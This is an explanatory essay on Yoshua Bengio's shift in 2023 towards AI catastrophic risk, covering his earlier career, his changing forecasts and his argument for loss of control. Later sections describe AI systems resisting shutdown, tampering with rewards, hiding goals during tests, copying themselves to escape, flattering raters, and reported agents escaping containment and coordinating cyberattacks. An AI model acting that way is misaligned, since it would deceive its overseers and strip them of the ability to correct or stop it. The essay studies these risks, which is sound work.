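# Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI risk in 2023 and what he has produced since

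## Who Bengio was before 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, born in Paris in 1964, who teaches at the Université de Montréal. With Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, he developed deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award for it. He decided in 2023 to spend the rest of his career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to the *Yoshua Bengio* page of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. By 2023, he had worked on neural networks for more than thirty years and had argued in public for at least six about how people should use them.

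### Deep learning, Mila and the Turing Award

A neural network learns from examples, whereas in conventional programming a person writes out every step. The network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. To get a network to recognise cats, engineers feed it labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. A "deep" network has many layers. According to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019), the professional society that gives the Turing Award, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun belonged to a small group still committed to neural networks by the early 2000s, and their colleagues in AI were sceptical. Fast graphics processors and very large datasets later made the approach dominant.

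The society credited Bengio with several pieces of work. In the 1990s he combined neural networks with statistical models of sequences, and AT&T and NCR used the ideas in a system for reading handwritten cheques. In 2000 he published a way to represent each word as a long list of numbers. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so what a network learns about "cat" partly carries over to "dog". His group later introduced a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a translation network give more weight to the relevant words of the original as it produces each new word. With Ian Goodfellow he developed generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other.

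Yoshua Bengio had long experience building research organisations before he founded one for AI safety. His website lists a doctorate from McGill University in 1991, a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a year at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where he worked in the group of Larry Jackel and LeCun. He joined the Université de Montréal in September 1993 and started a laboratory that became Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Mila expanded in 2017 through a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill, and became an independent nonprofit in 2018. It had 300 researchers at the time of the Turing Award and has since grown into a community of more than 1,400 people. Bengio also led the application for a Canadian federal grant of $93.6 million, the largest his university had ever received, and co-founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's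 main conferences.

Hinton was a vice-president at Google when the award came, and LeCun held a similar post at Facebook. Bengio stayed at the university. "I'm really an academic at heart," he told TIME in 2023. He did have commercial ties, including Element AI, a Montreal company he co-founded in 2016, which sold its operations to the software firm ServiceNow in 2020.

His standing among scientists partly explains why governments listened to him afterwards. He was already the most cited computer scientist in the world in 2018, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Yoshua Bengio OC FRS*. In October 2025 Mila announced in *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* that his work had passed one million citations on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic writing. The paper on generative adversarial networks alone accounts for more than 105,000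 of them. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *'Godfather of AI' Breaks Major Science Research Record*, calls Bengio's record outstanding but describes raw citation counts as "crude metrics". Google Scholar also includes preprints and books that other databases leave out. Citation counts measure how widely other researchers draw on his work rather than how well he judges risk.

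### Public work on bias, weapons and responsible AI

Bengio had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons by January 2017, when he attended a conference on beneficial AI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He also signed the Asilomar Principles, the 23 guidelines for AI that the conference produced. In Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), he agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that he had not thought much about AI safety before the meeting. He distinguished the danger of an AI system "not doing what we meant" from the danger of people using AI unethically, and thought the discussions had given too little attention to the second. One of the principles held that designers should be able to assure that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values. Bengio agreed except for the word "assured", since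 perfect alignment might not be possible, and suggested wording closer to "we'll do our best". He therefore knew of the problem that later became the focus of his career, but he dwelt more on inequality, the concentration of power, and malicious or careless use.

Bengio's first public cause was autonomous weapons. In November 2017, he and four co-authors, including Hinton, wrote a letter asking Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to make Canada the twentieth country to support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*). They argued on moral grounds that a machine should not determine who lives and dies, and on security grounds that such weapons would let wars run faster than people can follow. More than 650 people signed the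 letter. Bengio had also signed a letter to the United Nations that year from the founders of robotics and AI companies (Project Ploughshares, *Canadians among experts calling for UN action on killer robots*).

That same week the Université de Montréal began work on a broader document. Over the following year some 15 workshops brought together more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested parties, leading to *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, launched in December 2018. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the drafting, and Bengio is one of eighteen people credited. The text has ten principles, among them well-being, privacy, equity, democratic participation and prudence. Some of its detailed clauses require that any decision to kill be made by people and that developers not train systems in ways that reproduce discrimination. One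 clause calls it prudent to restrict access to an algorithm when its misuse would probably endanger public safety, although another asks that AI research remain open to all. The Declaration also calls for people to be able to verify at all times that a system does what it was programmed to do, but none of the ten principles deals with a system that resists correction.

Bengio explained his own reasons in an essay for The Conversation that month. After weapons, he listed job losses, for which he favoured a kind of guaranteed income, and then discrimination. He argued that a system that learns from records of human behaviour takes on the prejudices in those records. Predictive policing can make this worse, because police send more officers to districts that software identifies as at risk, those officers report more crime, and the new reports strengthen the bias in the data. Researchers were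 developing algorithms to reduce such effects, but he expected governments would have to force companies to use them. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) reported that he also told the journal *Nature* in an interview, "Self-regulation is not going to work." That week he joined more than two dozen other researchers in asking Amazon to stop selling its facial-recognition software to police departments.

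From 2019 Bengio co-chaired the Canadian government's advisory council on AI. In 2020, Canada and France invited him and the French roboticist Raja Chatila to chair the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body of governments and experts that began work that June. Bengio and Chatila described the group in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* as 32 experts whose task was to connect AI with the United Nations development goals. A year later it had 35 members from 20 countries. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists five committees, on drug discovery, climate and biodiversity, education, social media, and methods of governance such as audits. The group published advice to governments on using AI against climate change and studied whether social media recommendation systems push users towards harmful content.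 It found the existing research mixed and the methods weak, because outsiders could not run experiments on the platforms. It proposed that governments and companies run such experiments together, and chose New Zealand for the first case.

Bengio's term as co-chair had ended by January 2022, when Catherine Régis, a law professor at his university, took over (Mila, *Catherine Régis to co-chair the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, 2022). Bengio continued to co-lead the drug discovery project.

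Most of the methods he used after 2023 were therefore familiar to him: open letters, declarations, expert panels and calls for binding rules. His earlier campaigns focused mainly on how people, companies or states might use AI badly or carelessly, and very little on AI systems that might themselves act against people. An MIT Technology Review interview from those years contrasted his views with warnings of an existential threat. AI safety was also not yet his field of technical research.

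### Research on deliberate reasoning

Bengio's research concerned the gap between neural networks and human thought. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive, unconscious thinking (System 1), such as recognising a friend's face, from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), such as planning a journey through an unfamiliar city. In a December 2019 lecture at the field's largest conference, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio argued that past progress had come mostly in System 1 tasks, and that new tools were opening the way to reasoning, planning and an understanding of cause and effect. In his slides for a workshop that week, *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he labelled System 1 as current deep learning and System 2 as future deep learning.

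*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) gives the fullest account of this programme. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning method that makes it prefer some explanations of the data over others. Every method needs some, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples. The paper starts from the known problem that neural networks do well on new cases that resemble their training data but often fail when conditions change. People cope better, and Goyal and Bengio suggest this is because people separate stable mechanisms from passing circumstances. For example, the equation E = mc² holds everywhere, while a rule that a country's economy grows by 5 per cent a year may fit one set of records but fail once something in the country changes.

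They therefore proposed several assumptions for future networks. The concepts that people can put into words should correspond to causes and effects. A change in the world should usually trace back to a change in only a few of those causes. Knowledge should come in small, reusable pieces, and reasoning should proceed in short causal chains. They wrote that how to combine all this in one system was still an open question. They also argued that more data and computing power were "important but insufficient" without further assumptions of this kind.

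Bengio was still lecturing on the subject in July 2021. The work also led him to GFlowNets, a training method, and he wrote on his blog that he had "rarely been as enthusiastic" about one. After he turned to AI risk, he told the ACM ByteCast podcast that he had studied the gap between deep learning and human intelligence for most of his career, and that he now did so to understand what could go wrong.

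### Terms used in the debate about AI risk

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A phone keyboard makes similar predictions on a smaller scale when it suggests "tomorrow" after "see you", because that word has often followed. A large model uses far more text and far more context, and can write a whole letter. Bengio's group helped to develop two techniques these models use, the numerical representation of words and attention.

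Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A dog that gets a biscuit each time it sits will sit more often. For software, the reward is a number, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high numbers more likely. Engineers, like dog owners, can reward only what they can observe, so a dog that gets a biscuit whenever it looks hungry will learn to look hungry.

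An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome. For example, a travel assistant is an agent if it takes the instruction "get me to Toronto by Friday for under $200", compares the options, buys a ticket and rebooks when the train is cancelled. A website that only displays train times is not. Developers can use a language model as the core of an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser or a payment system.

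Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its developers or users intend. Suppose a video site wants to satisfy its viewers but trains its recommendation system to maximise the minutes they watch. If angry viewers watch for longer, the system will come to favour clips that make people angry, although nobody at the company wanted that. The problem may not show up in the company's figures, because the system is doing well on watch time.

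Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A robot vacuum cleaner that chews up the fringe of a carpet is misaligned, but its owner can switch it off. Misalignment is much more serious when people can't correct it, as would be the case if a household assistant ran the family's bank account, kept spending after its owners told it to stop, and had changed the passwords.

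The last term comes from statistics, and the safety design that Bengio proposed later depends on it. A Bayesian posterior is the set of probabilities assigned to competing hypotheses after prior beliefs have been updated on the data. Take a car that will not start. From experience, its owner gives a 60 per cent chance to a flat battery and 40 per cent to an empty tank, and for simplicity there are no other possibilities. These figures are the prior. The owner then turns on the headlights and finds them dim. Suppose that this happens in 90 per cent of cases with a flat battery and in 10 per cent of cases with an empty tank. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and divides by the total:

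P(flat battery, given dim lights) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

The owner should now be about 93 per cent confident that the battery is flat and 7 per cent confident that the tank is empty. These figures also depend on the starting belief. If the battery were new and the prior for a flat one only 10 per cent, the same dim headlights would raise it to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent, and it would be sensible to check the fuel before paying for another battery.

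## What changed his mind in 2023

Yoshua Bengio revised two beliefs in the first half of 2023. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away but came to expect it within 5 to 20 years. He also concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His fullest account of the change is an essay from 12 August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. The essay is a recollection, but readers can check much of it against his posts, interviews and testimony from the same months.

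### The argument he accepted in 2019

In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that misalignment could threaten humanity if people lost control of superhuman systems. Bengio endorsed the book as "essential reading if you care about our future". He wrote in his August essay that he had understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. At the time, he still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

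An online exchange from that year, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, shows what Bengio thought at the time. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell replied that a robot told only to fetch coffee already has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Bengio asked LeCun to answer this point and then summarised both sides. He thought the dispute depended on whether people could solve misalignment. He wrote that it wasn't clear they could, though it seemed reasonable to think they would in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would settle for a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell would not. He wanted more research on the problem, but told another participant that such machines were "not for tomorrow". He also worried that a careless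 or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if the safeguards were good.

His August essay lists the reasons he had not been worried. Laboratory systems were so incompetent that they were hard to see as a threat. Society would benefit greatly from AI well before it reached human level. Human-level systems would probably look quite different from current ones, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms for them. All of these reasons depend on human-level AI being far off, so a much shorter timeline would weaken them all.

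### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Some of its answers were incoherent, which suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate, System 2 reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental in the design and had mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data.

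That was awkward for someone who had argued in his own papers that reasoning needed further ingredients, but he did not drop the argument. In a blog post that month, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (Bengio and Hu, 2023), he and his doctoral student Edward Hu wrote that further scaling was unlikely to cure factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. They traced the problem to using a single network both to represent knowledge of the world and to work out answers. In the board game Go, a player needs to know only a few rules, but finding a good move takes a very large network. When one network does both jobs, it can form an overcomplicated picture of the world that fits the training text but fails on new cases. Bengio and Hu wanted to separate the two jobs and train the answering part with GFlowNets, the method Bengio's laboratory had been developing for over two years.

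On 29 March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*. He had not written the letter, and he told Craig Smith, host of the podcast Eye on AI, that he had proposed a change but "it didn't happen". He said he signed anyway, with little hope that companies would comply. In the same interview he called ChatGPT "very weak in terms of reasoning". It handled sums with one-digit numbers well but usually failed with three digits, even when he asked for each step.

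On 5 April he explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed the letter. He wrote that there had been an "unexpected acceleration" and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. The threshold he had in mind was the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human through text conversation. He worried most about people using machines that could pass it to manipulate opinion or concentrate power. He also mentioned autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, but as a longer-term risk that was harder to predict. He added that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, and he distanced himself from "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future. Bengio had by then changed his mind about the speed of progress, but his main fears were still close to those of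 his earlier campaigns.

Over the next few months, loss of control became more prominent in Bengio's thinking. AutoGPT, a program that turned a chatbot into an agent acting on the internet, showed him how easily anyone could do this. He read more about AI safety and found no method for keeping such agents under control, yet researchers, himself included, were racing to build them. He also took up Geoffrey Hinton's argument, from a lecture in May, that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon surpass it. Computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can, since speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other". The dates of their first warnings fit that account, but the argument about sharing knowledge came from Hinton.

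By July, loss of control was one of Bengio's three main scenarios. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that it could emerge "in as little as a few years".

### Beliefs, priorities and feelings

Bengio's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive varied a little that summer. In June, Global News reported that he expected AI that could reason through any task a human could in a few years to a few decades (Mannie, 2023). In the July testimony he said a few years to a couple of decades, down from his previous estimate of a few decades to a century. In August he wrote "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence", and described his old estimate as decades to centuries. Only the August estimate includes a probability, which makes it the easiest to test.

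He also estimated the danger. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him as putting the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 per cent. The inputs he gave in mid-2023 were a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within a decade, a greater than 50 per cent chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale, and perhaps a 50 per cent chance of holding off such attacks. If the middle figure is 80 per cent, the product matches his total:

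0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2

If the middle figure is 60 per cent, the result is 15 per cent. The inputs are personal judgements, and the calculation covers only the first decade.

Expecting human-level AI soon does not by itself lead to alarm. In his Senate testimony, Bengio said that LeCun, like Hinton and himself, expected it within a few years to a couple of decades, but LeCun opposed a pause. Pringle (2023) reported in Fortune, in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, that LeCun favoured regulating products but saw no point in regulating research and development. He and Bengio differed about control. LeCun had argued in 2019 that engineers could put safeguards into a machine's objective and add new ones when problems appeared. Bengio now believed that nobody had a reliable way to do this.

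His research priorities changed more slowly than his beliefs. In the spring he told Smith that GFlowNets and models of the world were a good part of his group's research. In late August, according to TIME, he still only intended to start shifting towards technical work on safety. His own laboratory's progress gave him a reason to shift, because it was part of why he expected human-level AI soon. If that research succeeded, it would bring human-level AI closer before anyone knew how to control it.

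The change was also painful. Bengio told TIME it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. In June, introducing his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. In August he wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild and the days when he wished he could brush these worries aside.

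The widely repeated claim that Bengio feels "lost" over his life's work needs correcting. On 31 May the BBC published *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, and Fortune carried the story the same day. Bengio replied in an August essay that he had never made this statement to the BBC or any other outlet. The BBC's article quotes him as saying "You could say I feel lost", so the two accounts conflict, but the BBC added the phrase "over his life's work". It also shortened his preceding sentence. By his account, he had said the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society. He explained that he had been questioning whether the current direction of his research fitted his values. In the same essay, however, he called himself "wrong and short-sighted" for having ignored the harmful uses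 of his science.

### Why researchers disagree, and how he later judged himself

In his August essay, Bengio also tried to explain why capable colleagues with similar values disagree so strongly about the risk. He gave a mainly psychological explanation, that researchers want to think of themselves as good people doing useful work. An argument that the work may be destructive threatens that self-image, so they brush it aside or look for a reassuring reply. He asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine their motives, and he criticised both certainty about doom and ridicule of the danger.

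He compared the disagreement to a problem in statistics. Several models can fit the same data and still make very different predictions where data are scarce. Nobody has data on living with machines more intelligent than people, so experts who accept the same facts can expect very different futures. The Bayesian response is to give some weight to every view consistent with the evidence and with logic, even the unwelcome ones.

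People can also agree on a probability and disagree about what to do. Bengio's example was the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10 per cent chance and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio sided with Szilard on how to make decisions, but held that scientists should not claim more than they can support.

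The psychological explanation cannot show who is right. A researcher may dismiss a danger for selfish reasons and still be right that it is small, and someone who warns of disaster may enjoy the attention or sense of purpose. Bengio acknowledged that biases probably still affected his thinking.

Bengio judged his earlier self more harshly in an October 2026 open letter urging researchers to leave the leading AI companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that he had minimised his colleagues' arguments and fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much", and he felt he had no choice.

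He had already expressed some of this self-criticism in 2023, when he wrote of "somehow looking the other way". The sudden decision is harder to reconcile with the 2023 account, in which he responded to ChatGPT by looking for its mistakes and grew concerned gradually through the winter and spring. His posts from March and April support the 2023 account.

The 2019 exchange only partly supports the claim that he minimised the arguments. He pressed LeCun to answer Russell and called for research, but he treated the danger as remote and probably solvable, much as he describes in the letter. No document can establish his motives. Many AI researchers shared his earlier timeline, and the systems of 2019 were weak, so an honest mistake about the pace of progress could explain much of the delay. The letter's purpose may also have shaped his account, because he was asking employees to question their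 own reasons for staying. A story of self-deception followed by a decision suits that request better than one of months of reading and doubt.

### From fluent language to a short timeline

ChatGPT's command of language was weaker evidence that human-level AI was near than it may have seemed. Such fluency should shorten estimates of the time until its arrival only if fluency would be unlikely while other abilities were still far away. Bengio told the Senate that ChatGPT showed mastery of "at least surface-level language". By his account, Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients, whereas Bengio and LeCun thought parts of reasoning were still missing.

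His timeline of a few years or a couple of decades depended on a further premise, that a breakthrough on the missing parts could be close. He told the senators that his own work led him to believe this. Outsiders could hardly check the claim, which concerned a method he had helped to invent. The speed of recent progress was better public evidence. In December 2023, he reminded another Senate meeting that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, "could not reliably count to ten" (Bengio, 2023, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*).

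Some of his contemporaries doubted that this pace would last. Before the release of GPT-4, Gary Marcus argued in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that scaling would not be enough, and described offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2029. Mannie reported that some critics thought the warnings exaggerated the speed of progress and gave technology companies free publicity. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told the BBC that society should focus on "very concrete harms" such as bias, predictive policing and misinformation. Her objection was about priorities and would apply even if Bengio's dates were right.

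His range runs from August 2028 to August 2043, counted from August 2023. It is too early in late 2026 to score the forecast, but progress since he made it favours the early end. Reasoning, the main gap he had identified, narrowed quickly. In September 2026, Bengio described in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* how developers train models to reason. They first train a model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for working through a private chain of thought to a correct answer. This resembles part of what he told Smith in 2023, that a network could learn to reason through a sequence of steps followed by a reward. His description of current training does not include the separate model of the world that he and Hu had recommended. He was right that reasoning was close, but developers achieved much of it with the kind of single large network he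 had expected to fall short.

His forecasts of harm are harder to assess. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, submitted to a US advisory committee in August 2023, Bengio (2023) expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security directly within one to three years, and placed loss of control further along the scale of risks. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he expected major risks from AI models in five to ten years but warned that people should prepare for them sooner. Less than a year later, in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control. AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. These incidents were less severe than the catastrophes he feared, but by his account an early form of the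 problem had arrived sooner than the five to ten years he gave in 2025.

### More optimism in January 2026

Bengio's outlook had shifted again by January 2026, when he told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He credited research at LawZero, which had made him "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. His confidence rested on Scientist AI, his proposed system for explaining and predicting the world without pursuing goals of its own. Goldman attributed the change to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough.

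Bengio said that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". That is consistent with what he said at the time, since TIME quoted him in 2023 as saying that the situation "looks desperate for humanity". But he soon had an idea. By June 2023 he was describing to Mannie an AI modelled on an impartial scientist, which would answer questions and have no goals. Between then and 2026 he became much more confident that it would work.

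He acknowledged to Goldman that few researchers concerned with catastrophic risk shared this confidence. He was also speaking as the founder of LawZero on the day it announced its board. He did not claim that a technical solution would be enough, because people could still use a safe method to dominate others and because developers had to have it ready before more dangerous systems became too powerful.

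He became more alarmed about events even though he was optimistic about the design. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI, as RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reported. In the October letter he wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI under human control, but that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and people.

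## The argument that AI could escape human control

Bengio's work since 2023 rests on the argument that people could lose control of an AI system that is more capable than they are, pursues a goal they did not intend and has room to act. He first made this argument in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where he defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He wrote that no such system existed yet. He concluded that once people know how to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans across the board, someone could build a rogue one, though he did not claim that anyone necessarily would.

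### Machines can exceed human ability

Biologists agree that the brain is a complex machine, so Bengio infers that engineers who understood its principles could build something equally intelligent. He wrote that anyone who rejects this must believe either that intelligence needs a supernatural ingredient or that it depends on more than computations other hardware could run.

A machine that learned as well as a person would then surpass people. Hinton had already stressed how fast computers can share what they learn. Bengio added that an AI system can copy itself onto any number of machines it has access to, read the whole internet, and draw far more power than a brain. A brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips for training a leading language model uses around a million watts.

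In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Bengio wrote that AI could lead to superintelligence once it matched the best people at AI research, even if it lacked other human abilities. The developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies without a break and use them to build more capable systems, perhaps going from human level to superintelligence in months.

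Bengio thinks the danger depends on what a system can do and what goals it has, so it doesn't matter to his argument whether, as some critics say, language models only predict the next word or machines will never be conscious. He told the World Economic Forum that there was no need to invoke consciousness. A stronger objection is that research may meet an obstacle nobody has foreseen. Bengio granted this in his 2023 FAQ and replied that his concern did not depend on current methods being sufficient. The premise establishes that superhuman AI is possible, and for its date he relies on the forecasts described above.

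### Training can produce goals that nobody specified

The simplest way for an AI system to get a catastrophic goal is for a person to give it one. Someone did this as a joke in 2023 with a program called Chaos-GPT, which was too weak to do any harm. Most of Bengio's argument, however, is about goals that nobody chose to give the system.

People cannot write down everything they want. Bengio gave the example of an AI system that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus to kill much of the population, because its instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. He compared such systems to corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful things without hurting anyone, but it can only instruct them to make a profit within the law. Some companies find loopholes, some lobby to change the law, and some pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than stopping.

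In 2024 he described the problem more formally. Suppose developers give a system a main goal, G, and a set of safety instructions, S, in ordinary language. There is no problem if the system can easily achieve G while respecting every reading of S. But if the two conflict, it has to search for a plan that satisfies both, and it is likely to find a reading of S that fits the wording but defeats the purpose. For example, a delivery company might tell its software to cut costs and never let drivers work more than ten hours. If drivers cannot finish their routes in ten hours, the software might record the time they spend loading as a break. A more capable system finds more of these loopholes because it searches better.

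*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the developers specify the right goal but the system learns a different one that led to the same behaviour in training. A dog that never climbs on the sofa during training may have learned only to stay off it while someone is watching. Tests that resemble the training would not reveal the difference.

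In September 2026 Bengio traced unintended goals to the way developers train current models. People wrote the training text in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that imitates the text reproduces some of those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, completed tasks and behaviour that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague target, and a system can win it by flattering or deceiving the raters. This is how Bengio explains sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. After training, the system behaves as if rewards were still coming. Bengio notes that words such as "seek" are shorthand when applied to these systems, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight.

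Bengio argues that a system can understand what people want without acting on it. He is answering the objection that a superhuman system would understand people's wishes without having them spelled out. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a victim's wishes very well. Bengio acknowledged in 2023 that no one knew how much harm a given misalignment would cause, and many unintended goals would probably be only a nuisance. The rest of his argument is about why some would be much worse.

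### Almost any goal favours survival and control

Bengio expects staying in operation to help an AI system with almost any goal, because it cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off. He expects gaining knowledge and control over its surroundings to help too. A system could pursue these instrumental goals without any ill will towards people.

The reasoning is clearest for a system that maximises reward. If it could take over the mechanism that issues the reward, it could give itself the maximum indefinitely. It would then have a reason to stop people from repairing the mechanism or shutting the system down. Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical result from 2022 that this combination of tampering and self-preservation is the best way to maximise reward where feasible. They add that a leading developer had already seen one model try and fail to tamper with its reward. Even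 so, a trained network may never find the best strategy.

LeCun's objections from the 2019 exchange apply to this premise. He argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, that engineers don't have to give machines the survival instinct that animals evolved, and that they can keep adding safeguards.

Bengio agrees that nobody should give an AI the goal of surviving, but he thinks some people might do it anyway, either because they would welcome AI as humanity's successor or because they want a more human-like companion. An AI could also acquire this goal without anyone intending it, as a step towards another goal or by imitating human writing, in which self-preservation is a common theme. Legislators have had many chances to close the loopholes that companies find in laws, but Bengio doubts that people would have as many chances to fix the safeguards on a superintelligent system.

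His reply shows that a machine could resist shutdown without a survival instinct, but not how strongly it would resist. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or whose goal includes accepting correction, has much less to gain by resisting. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons and narrow knowledge among the ways to reduce the risk. Bengio and LeCun therefore disagree mainly about whether engineers can make such limits hold in general-purpose agents. Bengio also expects competition between companies and between countries to favour systems with more autonomy.

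### From a misaligned goal to irreversible harm

A misaligned system can do great harm only if it has the ability and the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues call the actions open to a system its "affordances". A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. An AI system on an isolated computer can still influence the people who talk to it. Internet access gives it many more options, since the head of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely. Even without robots, it could pay or persuade people to do physical work.

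A system weaker than its operators would have a reason to hide its goal and behave well until it could succeed, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of safety. Switching the system off might not work. In the FAQ, Bengio lists several obstacles: the system might gain power too quickly or too quietly for people to react, it might have copied itself elsewhere, and people who depended on its services might oppose the shutdown.

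Bengio does not count on bargaining with a superintelligent system, because deals between countries tend to hold when neither side can be sure of defeating the other, and such a system might be sure of defeating humanity. He and his colleagues compare humanity to a native species facing an invasive one, because companies are designing AI to do what people do now.

Bengio's May 2023 post said little about another obstacle, that a rogue system might have to overcome everyone else's AI systems. Some people argue that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good ones would win because there are more good people. Bengio answered in 2024 that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee a well-behaved system, and that attack may be easier than defence. An attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while the defenders would still have to find a cure. People rarely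 use such weapons, partly because they might infect themselves, but an AI system would not face that risk. This is a good answer to the claim that greater numbers guarantee safety, but it does not show that attackers would usually win. Bengio says the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence.

### Why even a small probability would justify precaution

In the FAQ, Bengio invited readers to make their own estimate from four probabilities, assuming that society and regulation do not change. P<sub>A</sub> is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman system at a cost a midsize company can afford. P<sub>B</sub> is the probability that someone will then deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal, and P<sub>C</sub> that someone will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P<sub>D</sub> is the probability that existing defences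 will prevent a catastrophe. The approximate risk is:

P<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous events happens, if they are independent. If P<sub>B</sub> is 0.5 and P<sub>C</sub> is 0.6, for example, that chance is 0.8, which gives Bengio's total of 20 per cent. If nobody set a catastrophic goal on purpose, it would fall to 0.6 and the total to 15 per cent. Readers cannot tell from a single overall figure such as his 20 per cent how much of the risk comes from malice and how much from misalignment.

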